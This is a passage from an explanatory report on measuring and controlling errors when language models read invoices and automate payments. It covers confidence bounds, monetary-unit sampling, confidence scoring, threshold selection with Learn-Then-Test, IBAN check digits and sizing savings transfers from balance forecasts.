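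The three readers then discussed the 152 descriptions they had split on. Only one reader had chosen "research" for 84 of these, yet the group settled on "research" for 46 of the 84, so discussion gave different results from a majority vote. The estimated total ranged from $10.1 billion to $14.0 billion depending on whose labels Koomullil used. That range was 2.7 times as wide as the 95% confidence interval from sampling, so a larger sample would not have resolved it. Copying an account number leaves much less room for disagreement, but deciding whether the firm owes the money can be just as difficult.

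The firm can use its existing record of what clerks approved and paid as labels for the test, but this record contains every mistake that nobody noticed. If a clerk once paid a forged invoice, the test will count a model as right for paying it and wrong for holding it. The amount paid can also differ from the amount invoiced for good reasons, such as a credit note that the clerk deducted. And if the record lists only payments, the test will contain none of the invoices that clerks rejected, which are the ones the model most needs to hold.

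Past approvals are still useful for finding cases to examine. The firm can run the model on 10,000 old invoices and have annotators look at every one where the model and the record differ. They should also check a random sample of the rest, because the model and the clerk may have made the same mistake.

A second language model is not a good substitute for the annotators. In Koomullil's study, three language models all differed from the readers' final answer on 3.8% of the descriptions, compared with the 0.2% expected if their errors had been independent. Models can therefore agree on a wrong answer, and a test that relies on their agreement will miss those errors.

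### Error rates by customer group

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate for one group. Suppose 9,000 of the firm's invoices are printed and 1,000 come from sole traders who write them by hand. If the model gets 0.5% of the printed invoices and 5.5% of the handwritten ones wrong, it makes 100 errors, or 1% overall. The error rate on invoices from the sole traders, who may be least able to wait for their money, is 11 times the rate for other suppliers.

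A bank's automated checks can make more errors for some groups of customers than for others. A fraud screen trained mainly on people with monthly salaries may hold more legitimate transfers from people with irregular incomes. A payee-name check may fail more often for names that banks spell in several ways. The bank should report wrong payments and wrong holds separately for each group.

Small groups need extra test cases. If a group sends 5% of the invoices, a random test set of 3,000 will contain about 150 from that group. Even if the model gets all 150 right, its error rate on that group could still be as high as 2%, by the calculation in the next part. The firm can include more of the group's invoices in the test, but it must then weight each error rate by the share of all invoices it represents, not by the share of the test set. Here, the overall error rate is 0.95 times the rate for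 everyone else plus 0.05 times the rate for the group.

A sample that gives a good overall figure may be unreliable for individual groups. In Koomullil's study, the 95% intervals for single universities contained the true figure less than 95% of the time, for universities of every size.

### What an error-free test proves

Suppose the model makes no errors on n test invoices. Its true error rate, p, could still be above zero, because a model that seldom fails will often pass a short test. If the invoices are independent, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper confidence bound, U, is the error rate at which this chance falls to a small value α, such as 5%:

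(1 − U)ⁿ = α, so U = 1 − α^(1/n).

If a model processes 300 test invoices without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is 0.99%. For n error-free invoices, the bound is approximately 3/n. The 95% means that a model with an error rate at or above the bound would pass the test without an error at most 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular model's error rate is below the bound.

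Solving for n gives ln α / ln(1 − η), the number of error-free invoices needed to show that the error rate is below a limit η. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, Lonkar calculates 2,995 invoices. For 1 in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000, which is three months of its invoices. If two annotators label each invoice at $4 per label, the smaller test costs about $24,000 and the larger about $240,000.

One error raises the bound considerably. U is then the rate at which the chance of seeing no more than one error is α:

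(1 − U)ⁿ + nU(1 − U)ⁿ⁻¹ = α.

One error in 2,995 invoices raises the upper bound on the error rate from 0.100% to 0.158%, or about 1 in 630. If the test finds one error, the firm needs a sample of 4,742 invoices to show a rate below 1 in 1,000.

| Limit to show with 95% confidence | Invoices needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
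| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,400 | about 63,000 |

The firm has to choose a row and column before it starts testing. Suppose it tests 2,995 invoices and extends the test to 4,742 if it finds one error. A model with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would then pass about 7.6% of the time, not 5%. If the firm corrects the model after finding the error, the new version needs a new test.

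For a $50,000 invoice, the break-even chance of an error was 1 in 8,750. Showing that the model makes errors less often than that takes about 26,200 error-free cases. The firm receives 40 invoices over $10,000 each month, so it would need more than 50 years to collect that many.

Setting a separate error limit for each field requires a larger test sample. If the firm uses a 95% bound for each of five fields, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 25%. Lonkar suggests dividing the permitted 5% among the limits. Each field then needs a 99% bound, and the number of invoices the firm must test without finding an error, to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000, rises from 2,995 to 4,603. The firm can avoid the larger sample if every field has the same limit and the error rate for whole invoices meets it, because no field can have a higher error rate than the invoice as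 a whole.

The formulas require independent cases, and invoices from the same supplier are not independent. A model that can read a supplier's layout will probably read all of that supplier's invoices correctly, so each invoice after the first adds little information. Suppose a test has 3,000 invoices, 50 from each of 60 suppliers. In the extreme case, where the model gets each supplier's invoices either all right or all wrong, the test contains only 60 independent cases. If it finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is then 4.9% instead of 0.1%.

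Real tests usually fall somewhere in between. The correlation ρ measures how alike invoices from the same supplier are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than other invoices and 1 in the extreme case. With m invoices per supplier, a sample of n invoices is equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 invoices are equivalent to about 508 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.6%. For a given number of invoices, the firm therefore learns more by sampling more suppliers and taking fewer invoices from each.

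### Sampling dollars instead of invoices

If the firm checks 300 randomly chosen invoices and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its invoices, or about 100, are wrong. But those 100 could include all 40 invoices over $10,000, which are worth $800,000 in total.

To put an upper bound on the error in dollars, auditors use monetary-unit sampling, which selects items with probability proportional to their amount. Before release, the firm can run the model on a past month's invoices, list the payments the model would have made, and sample from that list. The same method works for payments already made.

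To select 300 dollars from $5 million, the firm divides the total by 300, which gives an interval of $16,667. It puts the payments in a random order, calculates a running total of their amounts and chooses a random starting point between 1 and 16,667, say dollar 4,100. It then selects that dollar and every 16,667th dollar after it. The clerks check the whole payment that contains each selected dollar.

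| Payment | Dollars it covers in the running total | Selected dollars |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1 to 500 | none |
| $3,800 | 501 to 4,300 | 4,100 |
| $200 | 4,301 to 4,500 | none |
| $50,000 | 4,501 to 54,500 | 20,767, 37,433 and 54,100 |
| $900 | 54,501 to 55,400 | none |

A $500 payment has a 3% chance of selection, and any payment of $16,667 or more is certain to be selected. Because a large payment can contain several selected dollars, the clerks check fewer than 300 payments.

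The earlier formula now applies to dollars. If all 300 selected dollars are in correct payments, the upper bound on the share of wrong dollars is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. On $5 million, that is about $50,000. To reduce the bound to $5,000, the firm would need to select about 3,000 dollars.

Calculating the average error in the sample and adding a margin based on how much the errors vary doesn't work well if all 300 dollars are correct, because the margin is then zero. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes this difficulty in both election and financial audits. Errors are typically zero or small but can be large, which can make approximations based on standard statistical distributions very inaccurate. Audit software therefore adds an allowance even when the sample contains no errors, as HighBond's vendor guide *Evaluating errors in a monetary unit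 sample* explains.

Many wrong payments are wrong by only part of their amount. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines the error in an item as the difference between its true and recorded amounts, divided by the recorded amount. If the model would pay $500 on an invoice for $450, the error is 0.1, so each selected dollar in that payment counts as a tenth of an error.

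Suppose this is the only error among the 300 selected dollars. Each selected dollar represents $16,667, so the best estimate of the total overpayment is a tenth of that, or $1,667. For the upper bound, auditors often use the Stringer bound, a formula from the 1960s. One complete error would raise the bound from about $49,700 to $78,600. The formula adds a tenth of this increase, giving about $52,600. The Stringer bound is usually conservative, meaning that the true total falls below it more often than the stated 95% of the time.

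Sampling by amount can overlook underpayments and missing payments because the chance of selection depends on what the model would pay, not on what the firm owes. A $500 invoice that the model reads as $50,000 is certain to be sampled, but a $50,000 invoice read as $500 has only a 3% chance. If the model wrongly holds an invoice and pays nothing, there is no payment to select. HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling* recommends the method for data with few errors, more overstatements than understatements and no zero-dollar items. Shekhar and colleagues assume that an error can't exceed the recorded amount, but paying $500 on a $50,000 invoice is an error of $49,500.

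To find missing payments, the firm has to sample from a list that includes them, such as the invoices in the incoming mailbox, the deliveries in the warehouse records, or suppliers' statements of unpaid invoices. It can then check whether the model would have paid for each item correctly and on time.

None of these bounds covers mistakes by the people doing the checking. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the US audit regulator PCAOB, distinguishes sampling risk, which comes from examining only some items, from nonsampling risk, which comes from everything else. If a clerk checks only that the amount on a forged invoice matches the payment, the clerk will record no error and the bound will be too low. The clerk also has to check the order, the delivery and the account number.

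### Using the model's output to check fewer payments

Checking hundreds of payments by hand is expensive, so researchers have tried to use a model's own estimates to reduce the number of checks. Shekhar and colleagues call their method a risk-limiting financial audit, after a similar procedure for elections. The auditor chooses a width ε and a permitted chance of failure δ. The audit must produce an interval no wider than ε that contains the true misstated share of the money with probability at least 1 − δ. If both are 5%, the firm would know the misstated part of its $5 million to within a range of $250,000, with at least 95% probability.

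The auditor draws one payment at a time, with probability proportional to its amount, and recalculates the interval after each check. The calculation uses imaginary bets. For each possible misstated share, such as 3%, a gambler starts with $1 and bets on the result of each check, at odds that would be fair if the true share were 3%. If the true share is 3%, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so the auditor rules out 3% if the gambler reaches that amount. The remaining shares form the interval, and the auditor stops when it is narrow enough. The 5% limit applies to the whole series of checks, so the auditor can look at the result after each one without the problem that affected the extended test above.

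A model that predicts how wrong each payment is can shorten the audit. If the auditor knows that the predictions are accurate to within a certain percentage, it is best to draw payments with probability proportional to the amount times the predicted error. This accuracy is usually unknown for a new set of records, so the auditor draws by amount alone and compares the predictions with the errors found so far. The calculation gives the predictions more weight the more closely they match those errors, and almost none if they are useless. The interval is valid whether or not the predictions are accurate.

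Shekhar and colleagues tested this adjustment in simulations with 200 transactions, 40 of them large. It greatly reduced the number of checks when the predictions closely followed the true errors, and the reduction shrank as the predictions got worse. However, every simulated transaction contained some error, up to half its amount. Most of the firm's payments would contain none, so the reduction at the firm could be quite different.

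Koomullil's November 2026 study used real records, but of grants rather than payments. They covered $126.4 billion in grants with 121,070 distinct descriptions. A rule-based program and three language models labelled every description, while people labelled only a sample of 651. Koomullil grouped the descriptions by how the three language models had voted, then drew most of the sample from within these groups in proportion to dollars.

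The labels people assigned were used to correct the models' totals. For example, one combination of the models put research grants at $13.8 billion. The sample indicated that this was about $0.3 billion too high, so the corrected total was $13.5 billion. Eight different sets of predictions gave totals between $12.5 billion and $15.0 billion before correction, and between $13.4 billion and $13.8 billion after it. But using the best predictions narrowed the confidence interval by only 3%, because the sample design had already taken the models' votes into account. With a simple random sample of descriptions, the same predictions would have reduced the variance of the estimate by a factor of seven.

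Koomullil then tested whether the models could help choose which descriptions people should check. The method used 100 labels. It drew the first 25 descriptions in proportion to their dollar amounts and used their labels to calibrate the models' probabilities. It drew the other 75 using a mixture of two sampling weights, dollars alone and dollars multiplied by the model's uncertainty. In repeated trials on the 651 descriptions, the typical error in the estimated total was $1.36 billion, 42% lower than the $2.35 billion from dollar-weighted sampling alone. The reduction was between 9% and 36% when Koomullil treated a single reader's labels or the majority vote as the right answers. The trials counted each label as one unit of work, although producing it had taken three readings and sometimes a discussion.

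Choosing descriptions by dollars times uncertainty required calibrated probabilities. When the models' probabilities were uncalibrated and nearly all close to 0 or 1, choosing 100 descriptions this way gave a typical error of $2.39 billion, compared with $1.31 billion for dollars alone. The method rarely selected cases where the model was confident and wrong, and any it did select had an enormous effect on the estimate. Drawing half of the sample by dollars alone reduced the error to $1.41 billion. A firm that concentrates its checks on low-scoring invoices should therefore also check some high-scoring ones.

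The study also tested a rule for accepting the models' labels without a human check, with a limit on the share of accepted dollars that were mislabeled. With a 5% limit, the rule accepted 80% of the dollars not already in the sample. In tests on held-out descriptions, 0.6% of the accepted dollars were mislabeled. With a limit of 1% or 2%, the rule accepted nothing, because 651 labels were too few to show an error rate that low. It also accepted nothing at 5% when Koomullil treated either of two individual readers' labels as correct. Koomullil tested the rule on these data but does not guarantee that it will stay within its limit.

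In another experiment, Koomullil treated the accepted labels as correct and had people check only the remaining descriptions. With a 10% limit, the rule accepted labels for 98% of the dollars, and 2.6% of the accepted dollars had the wrong label. The 95% intervals contained the true total at most 8% of the time, because they left out the errors in the accepted labels. The firm would make the same mistake if it audited only the invoices its clerks review, so the audit sample has to include the invoices that the model pays on its own.

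## Choosing which invoices can be paid without review

The firm plans to pay 7,000 small invoices a month without review and send the doubtful ones to its clerks. Researchers call this selective prediction, and it depends on scores that separate correct readings from wrong ones.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates correctly read fields from misread ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correctly read field has a higher score than a randomly chosen misread one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means every correctly read field scores higher than every misread one.

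### Why a model's own confidence is a poor guide

The easiest score to obtain is the confidence the model itself reports. Jin and colleagues prompted two vision-language models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, to give a confidence from 0 to 100 for every value they extracted. The scores were often near 100, even for wrong values. On one document, Gemini returned the printing date in the footer as the issue date, with 99.5% confidence. On another, it returned the company making the payment as the customer, with 98.8% confidence, while Qwen returned the right customer with 95.0%. A threshold of 98% would have accepted both of Gemini's errors and rejected Qwen's correct answer.

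Another approach is to ask the model several times and measure how often its answers agree. This can reveal errors that vary between attempts, such as a blurred digit read first as 3 and then as 8, but it misses errors that recur. A model that confuses the printing date with the issue date will probably do so every time, so its answers will agree even though they are wrong. Jin and colleagues queried each document five times and found that agreement between the answers was no better a guide overall than a single stated confidence. The AUROC of the two signals ranged from 0.54 to 0.74.

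A third signal is the probability that a language model calculates for each token, or short piece of text, that it writes. These probabilities measure how predictable the text was, not whether it is right, so a model may assign a high probability to garbled text that it copies from a scan. *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) compared all three signals on invoices read by GPT-4o, an older model. The AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence, 0.71 for average token probability and 0.74 for agreement between five answers. The test covered only 267 fields, and Kumar works for Perfios, which sells document-processing software.

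Some newer models give confidence scores that better separate correct readings from wrong ones. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured an AUROC of 0.845 for the stated confidence of Claude Sonnet 5 on 800 shop receipts. At that level, the wrong field would still get the higher score in about one in six pairs of a wrong and a correct field. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.610 and used just 13 different confidence values. The firm therefore has to test the score again whenever it changes models.

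### How the OCBC system scores a field

The system that Jin and colleagues built at OCBC checks the model's answers against the page instead of relying on the model's own assessment of them. A separate text-recognition program first lists every word on the page and its position, and the system searches this list for the value that the model returned. If the value isn't there, the model has probably misread or invented it. If it appears several times, the system can't determine which occurrence the model used. On a simple invoice, for example, "500.00" might be both the price of an item and the total.

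The system then measures how legible the value is, using the sharpness and contrast of that part of the image, the height of the print, and the share of easily confused characters, such as 0 and O. It also compares the model's reading with the text-recognition program's.

The third step checks the position of the value. An invoice total is usually beside or below a label such as "Total due", so the system measures the distance and direction from the nearest label. It then finds up to 50 past documents with a similar layout. To compare layouts, it divides each page into a grid of 32 by 32 cells and marks those that contain text. The score rises if the field was in the same place on the similar documents. This check caught the printing date, which was legible but in the footer. The system gave that date a probability of 8.3% and the correct date, which Qwen had read, 94.3%.

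The system also checks whether the value is valid (for example, whether a date exists and whether the amounts add up) and whether a second model returned the same value. It then combines 34 measurements into one probability, using a program that adds up the results of many small decision trees and is trained on documents with known answers. When the two models disagree, the system keeps the value with the higher probability.

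Jin and colleagues attributed 49% of the influence on the final probability to position and layout, and 39% to legibility. The most influential single measurement was the number of similar past layouts, so the score works best for suppliers whose invoices the system has seen before.

Kumar's system also compares two readings, but gets both from the same model. It prompts the model once to extract each field by name and once to list whatever the page contains. A model asked for a purchase-order number may invent one if the invoice has none, but is less likely to when it only lists the page's contents. Adding the comparison to the other signals raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928.

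### Checking the arithmetic and the account number

Suppose the box supplier's invoice shows a net amount of $416.67, $83.33 in tax at 20%, and a total of $500.00. The code can check that the net amount plus tax equals the total, and that the tax is 20% of the net amount.

| Net, tax and total as read | Net + tax = total? | Tax = 20% of net? |
|---|---|---|
| 416.67, 83.33, 500.00 (correct) | Yes | Yes |
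| 416.67, 83.33, 416.67 (subtotal taken for total) | No | Yes |
| 426.67, 83.33, 510.00 (two misread amounts) | Yes | No |
| 41,667, 8,333, 50,000 (all decimal points missed) | Yes | Yes |

The last reading passes both checks even though the total is 100 times too high. A system that misreads the number format will make this mistake in every amount on the page, so the firm also needs the purchase order or a cap on payments to catch it. Agreement between two fields is also no evidence that either is right if both come from the same printed number. Jin and colleagues, for example, instructed the models in their prompt to use a single total as both the gross amount and the amount due.

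An IBAN contains two check digits. If an invoice gives the account as GB82 WEST 1234 5698 7654 32, a common example of the format, the check digits are 82.

1. Move the first four characters to the end, which gives WEST12345698765432GB82.
2. Replace each letter with a number, from A = 10 to Z = 35, which gives 3214282912345698765432161182.
3. Divide by 97. The IBAN is valid only if the remainder is 1, as it is here.

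If the model reads the final 2 of the IBAN as a 7, the remainder is 39 and the check fails. A single misread digit changes the long number by 1 to 9 times a power of ten, which is never a multiple of 97, so the check catches every such error. It also catches any swap of two different neighbouring digits. An entirely wrong string of digits has about a 1 in 97 chance of passing.

Validating an IBAN's check digits is valuable because models have trouble reading account numbers. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025) compared several models on clean invoices and found that they read IBANs significantly less accurately than other fields. But the check can't show whether the model picked the right account, because a page may contain two valid IBANs, such as the supplier's and the firm's own. US bank account numbers have no standard check digit, although the routing number that identifies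 the bank does.

The firm already takes account numbers from its supplier list, so it can compare the IBAN on the invoice with the one on the list and hold the payment if they differ.

### Setting the threshold with Learn-Then-Test

Once each invoice has a score, the firm has to choose a threshold for paying without review. If it labels a sample of invoices and takes the lowest threshold at which the sample's error rate is within its limit, that threshold may look safe only by luck. The risk grows with the number of thresholds the firm tries, just as it does when testing several versions of a model.

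The OCBC system uses a solution that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Learn then Test*. The firm chooses an error limit α and a permitted chance δ of exceeding it. The method then selects a threshold that, with probability at least 1 − δ, keeps the error rate among accepted cases at or below α. The version that suits payments works as follows.

1. Before looking at the labelled invoices, list the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest.
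2. At the strictest threshold, count the accepted invoices, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Calculate p, the probability of finding k errors or fewer among n invoices if the true error rate were exactly α.
4. If p is no more than δ, the threshold passes, and the firm tests the next one. At the first failure it stops and uses the last threshold that passed. If the strictest threshold fails, every invoice goes to review.

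Suppose the firm sets α at 0.2% and δ at 5%, and labels 6,000 independent invoices, each for up to $1,000. An invoice counts as an error if any of its critical fields is wrong.

| Threshold | Invoices accepted (n) | Errors (k) | p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 2,000 | 0 | 1.8% | Passes |
| 0.998 | 3,000 | 1 | 1.7% | Passes |
| 0.995 | 4,000 | 3 | 4.2% | Passes |
| 0.990 | 4,400 | 5 | 12.8% | Fails, so the firm stops |
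| 0.980 | 5,600 | 5 | 3.3% | Not tested |

The firm would set the threshold at 0.995 and pay two thirds of these invoices without review. It can't use 0.980, even though that threshold would have passed on its own.

The guarantee depends on stopping at the first failure. The firm can choose a threshold whose true error rate is above 0.2% only if the first such threshold on its list passes the test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If the firm tested all five thresholds and kept any that passed, it would have up to five chances of accepting one with too high an error rate. It could correct for this by requiring p to be at most 1% at each threshold, but then none of the five would pass.

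Labelling 6,000 invoices at the earlier price of $8 each costs $48,000. Labelling only a few hundred would not be enough, because at these settings a threshold needs at least 1,497 accepted invoices to pass, even if none of them has an error.

The method can also enforce several limits at once, such as one on wrong amounts and another on wrong payees. A threshold must pass the test for every limit. The firm doesn't have to divide δ among the limits, because a threshold that breaks one limit would be accepted only if it passed that limit's test. A candidate can also be a rule that sets a different threshold for each invoice size.

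*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a related method called conformal risk control, which limits the average of a loss that can only fall as the threshold rises. Wrong automatic payments as a share of all invoices, including those sent to review, meet this condition. The accepted-case error rate may not, and in the table it increases from 0.09% to 0.11% when the threshold rises from 0.980 to 0.990. If there are k wrong automatic payments among n labelled invoices, the method allows a threshold when (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no more than the limit α. With five errors in 6,000 invoices, the threshold of 0.980 just meets a limit of 0.1% of all invoices.

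This guarantee is weaker than Learn-Then-Test's because it holds only on average over many possible samples. Gurram tested a similar rule with a 10% limit by repeatedly splitting the receipts, setting the threshold on one part and measuring errors on another. The error rate averaged 9.6% but exceeded 10% in 47.5% of the splits, so a firm that sets its threshold once can't rely on the average to keep its own error rate within the limit.

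### How a guarantee can fail in practice

Gurram's tests on receipts also showed three ways a firm could misapply these methods. The tests covered 13,859 fields, and Claude Sonnet 5 had read only 49% of them correctly.

The first mistake is to use the same documents to train the score and to set the threshold. In one experiment with a 10% limit on the error rate, this gave a coverage of 41.6%, but the error rate was 12.7% and exceeded the limit in 95% of the data splits. Using separate documents for the two steps reduced coverage to 26.6% and the error rate to 9.2%.

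The second mistake is treating every field as independent. Fields on the same receipt, like invoices from one supplier, tend to be right or wrong together. Gurram estimates that this roughly halved the effective sample size.

The third problem is tied scores. A threshold accepts either all the fields that share a score or none. One of Gurram's data sets was accidentally missing a signal, which left 257 distinct scores instead of 1,702. The smallest group that a threshold could accept contained 245 fields, of which 11.4% were wrong, so no threshold could meet the 10% limit. Scores based on agreement between five answers inherently have this problem because they can take only a few values.

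### Results of the OCBC study

Jin and colleagues ran both models on 500 real invoices from the DocILE collection, 200 synthetic invoices from FATURA, and 200 advertising order forms from VRDU. The results below are for the full system, which chooses between the two models' answers.

| Collection | Fields each model read correctly | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, full system | Coverage at 10% error limit | Coverage at 5% error limit |
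|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 52% to 54% | 0.70 to 0.74 | 0.92 | 49% | 28% |
| Synthetic invoices | 60% to 64% | 0.60 to 0.61 | 0.997 | 72% | 68% |
| Advertising orders | 63% to 64% | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.93 | 71% | 41% |

Even without combining the two models' answers, the system's AUROC was at least 0.90 in every case. With stated confidence alone, coverage at the 5% limit was no more than 1.5%. The improvement is large and appears with both models, which is good evidence that checks against the page work better than a model's stated confidence.

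However, the share of fields the model reads correctly limits how far better scores can raise coverage. If a model reads 64% of fields correctly, a system with perfect scores could accept at most about 71% of all fields with a 10% error rate among those accepted. On the synthetic invoices, the system accepted 70.5% of Gemini's fields, almost reaching that maximum. On the real invoices, the maximum for Gemini was about 60% and the system accepted 43%. With a 5% error limit, the maximum was 57% and the system accepted only 21%. Better scores could therefore still raise coverage on real invoices, as could more accurate readings.

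### From fields to payments

If an invoice has four critical fields and the errors are independent, a 10% error rate per accepted field would make about 34% of invoices wrong, or 2,400 of the firm's 7,000. At 5% per field, about 1,300 invoices would be wrong. To keep wrong payments at 14, the firm would need an error rate of about 0.05% per field. The 10% and 5% limits are maximums, so the actual error rate may be lower, but test sets of 200 to 500 documents are too small to show a rate as low as 0.2% per invoice. Jin and colleagues give no value for δ, so the strength of their guarantee is unclear.

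The share of fields the system accepts is also a poor guide to the share of invoices the firm can pay without review, because an invoice qualifies only if the system accepts all its critical fields. If the system accepts each field 49% of the time, independently of the others, it will accept all four on only 6% of invoices. At 28%, the share is 0.6%. The true share could be much higher, because the system probably accepts most fields together on clear scans from familiar suppliers, but the study doesn't measure it.

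It also matters which fields the system accepts. The 19 field types on the real invoices include the supplier's email address and the payment terms, but no bank account number. The system could therefore reach high coverage mostly by accepting fields that have little effect on the payment. Lonkar wants confidence measured for the decision itself, which for the firm means one score for all the critical fields together. The Learn-Then-Test example above uses such a score.

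The rules for marking an answer correct affect all these figures. Jin and colleagues ignore case, accents and punctuation in names, but otherwise require an exact match. They count "Cumulus-Lake Charles KYKZ-FM" as wrong because the correct answer is "Cumulus-Lake Charles", although a payment to either name would probably reach the same company. Their rule for dates is much looser. Two dates match if they share at least two numbers in any order, so 3/9/2026 would count as a correct reading of 3/4/2026. A firm using this rule could pay an invoice months late without recording an error.

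Gurram's study shows how much such rules can affect the measured error rate. Three people independently checked 149 fields that the system had accepted under a 10% limit and found two errors, or 1.3%. The automatic marking had put the error rate near 10%. Across all the receipts, 21% of the readings it marked as errors were correct. Correcting for that would lower the rate only to about 8%, so the automatic marking was probably wrong far more often about the fields that the system accepted. Strict marking may also make the OCBC results look worse than they are. But Gurram's check covered only 149 fields, and the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from 0.2% to 4.8%, so it doesn't prove that a system is safe for payments.

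The guarantee also holds only if future invoices resemble the labelled ones. Drift, such as a new layout from a large supplier, can push the error rate above the limit.

Jin and colleagues reply that truly new layouts are rare because banks repeatedly process the same forms from the same parties. A new layout should get a low familiarity score and go to a person, and the system then adds it to its index. This is plausible for a business with regular suppliers, but the error limit applies to all accepted fields taken together, so it doesn't guarantee a low error rate for new layouts. *A Gentle Introduction* addresses this problem by calibrating each group separately. The firm could set one threshold for known suppliers and another for new ones, but it would need enough labelled invoices from each group. If the mix of suppliers changes but the model's accuracy on each kind of invoice doesn't,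 the firm can instead give more weight to labelled invoices of the kinds that have become more common.

Their second reply is that financial institutions must regularly check samples of processed items, including those the system approved by itself. These checks provide new labels for retraining the score and resetting the threshold. They help the firm adapt to change, but it will already have made some of the wrong payments by the time it finds them.

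Jin and colleagues found that the rules for arithmetic and check digits added little in their tests. They explain that most wrong values were well formed and that the documents contained no identifiers with check digits. They expect the rules to be more useful on documents with IBANs, and the calculation above supports this for misread account numbers. However, a forged invoice could get a high score for position and legibility if it copied a familiar supplier's layout.

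### Other tests and stricter limits

Gurram's results show how much coverage a firm loses by requiring a stronger guarantee. With a 10% limit that held only on average, the system accepted 32% of receipt fields. Coverage fell to 17% when Gurram required the limit to hold with 90% probability and treated fields as independent. Correcting for the similarity between fields on the same receipt reduced it to 14%. Treating whole receipts as the independent units, the most realistic assumption, reduced it to 6%, and in almost half of the splits the system could accept nothing.

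Tightening the error limit to 5% reduced coverage further, to about 12% of fields with the average guarantee and 5% with the stronger guarantee that treats fields as independent. The OCBC figure of 28% on real invoices is higher, but it isn't directly comparable because Gurram used receipts and gave the model only a text-recognition program's output, without the image.

How many answers can be cleared also depends greatly on the model. *Confidence Estimation for Financial Vision-Language Models in Chart and Document Understanding* (2026) pooled the answers of five models and could clear almost none of them at a 5% limit. The contrast was sharpest on a set of financial charts, where 1.0% of the pooled answers could be cleared, compared with 94.4% of the answers from a single model. Pooled results can therefore hide a model that is good enough, although reading a chart is a different task from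 reading an invoice.

Some figures from developers look much better than these. Kumar claims 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage on invoices, but this can't be right for the test described. About 196 of the 267 test fields (73.3%) were correct. Accepting 80% of the fields means accepting about 214, so at most 92% of those could be correct, even if the confidence score ranked every correct field above every incorrect one. Elsewhere, Kumar gives 99.1% as the accuracy in the highest band of scores, which is possible if that band contains fewer fields.

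*MADP* (2026) reports its developers' own figures for an invoice system in live use up to January 2026. The system handled 97% of documents, and the other 29 went to older software or a manual web portal. People could still check and correct what the system had read, so the 97%, which the developers call an automation rate, is not the share of invoices processed without review. The developers left the 29 documents out of their accuracy figures, reasoning that they had never entered the system.

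In tests on cheques, dates caused more trouble than the other critical fields. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) scored models on 750 cheques using F1, which combines the share of returned values that are correct with the share of true values that the model found. GPT-4.1 (2025) scored 0.963 on amounts, 0.856 on payees and 0.791 on dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) found nearly every date but returned 686 wrong ones along with 304 correct ones. Smaller models trained on such cheques matched or beat the commercial systems on dates, because they had learned to copy only the date that mattered. A firm that receives many documents of one type may therefore gain more from training a model on them than from buying a larger one.

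None of these studies tests invoices at an error limit below 5%. The closest comparison is *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026), which tested fraud screening on three collections of transactions. With errors among automatic approvals limited to 0.1%, the system could automate 67.4% of decisions on one collection, 3.4% on another and none on the third. The firm can't tell from such figures how many of its own invoices would qualify at a limit of 0.2%, so it has to label a sample and run the test itself.

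## Decisions made from account records: automatic transfers and fraud holds

A system has to estimate from account records how much a customer can spare this week and whether the person sending a transfer is the account holder. Unlike the amount due on the box supplier's invoice, neither is stated in any document.

### Sizing a transfer from a forecast

A savings service reads the past transactions in a customer's current account and estimates when wages arrive, which bills are regular and how much everyday spending varies. It then forecasts the lowest balance the account will reach before the next income arrives. A forecast of only the month-end balance would miss an overdraft on the 15th if the account was back in credit by the end of the month.

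The service needs the probability of each possible low point, not a single figure. One way to get it is to simulate the coming weeks 10,000 times, drawing the spending from the customer's past weeks, and to record the lowest balance each time. Call this lowest balance M and the transfer s. Moving s dollars overdraws the account if M is less than s. If the service accepts a probability ε of an overdraft, it moves the largest s for which

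P(M < s) ≤ ε.

If no positive amount meets this condition, it moves nothing.

Suppose a customer has $1,900 in her account on the 10th of the month. She pays $900 in rent on the 15th and about $200 in other bills, and spends about $25 a day. Her balance should fall to about $350 by the 27th, the day before her wages arrive. Suppose also that the simulations give the chances below, the overdraft fee is $30, and savings earn 4% a year.

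| Transfer | Chance of an overdraft | Average cost in fees | One month's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 0.1% | $0.03 | $0.10 |
| $120 | 1% | $0.30 | $0.40 |
| $200 | 10% | $3.00 | $0.67 |
| $350 | 50% | $15.00 | $1.17 |

A service that moved a customer's whole expected surplus of $350 into savings would overdraw her account half the time. If the service limits the chance of an overdraft to 0.1%, it moves $30. People also save for reasons other than interest, but the expected cost of overdrafts grows much faster than the amount saved.

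### Why the average forecast error is the wrong measure

Suppose one forecast is always off by $60, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Another is off by $20 in 99 cases out of 100 and $400 too high in the other. The second has a smaller average error, $24 compared with $60. But if the service always leaves a margin of $200, the first forecast never causes an overdraft, while the second causes an overdraft in one of every 100 transfers.

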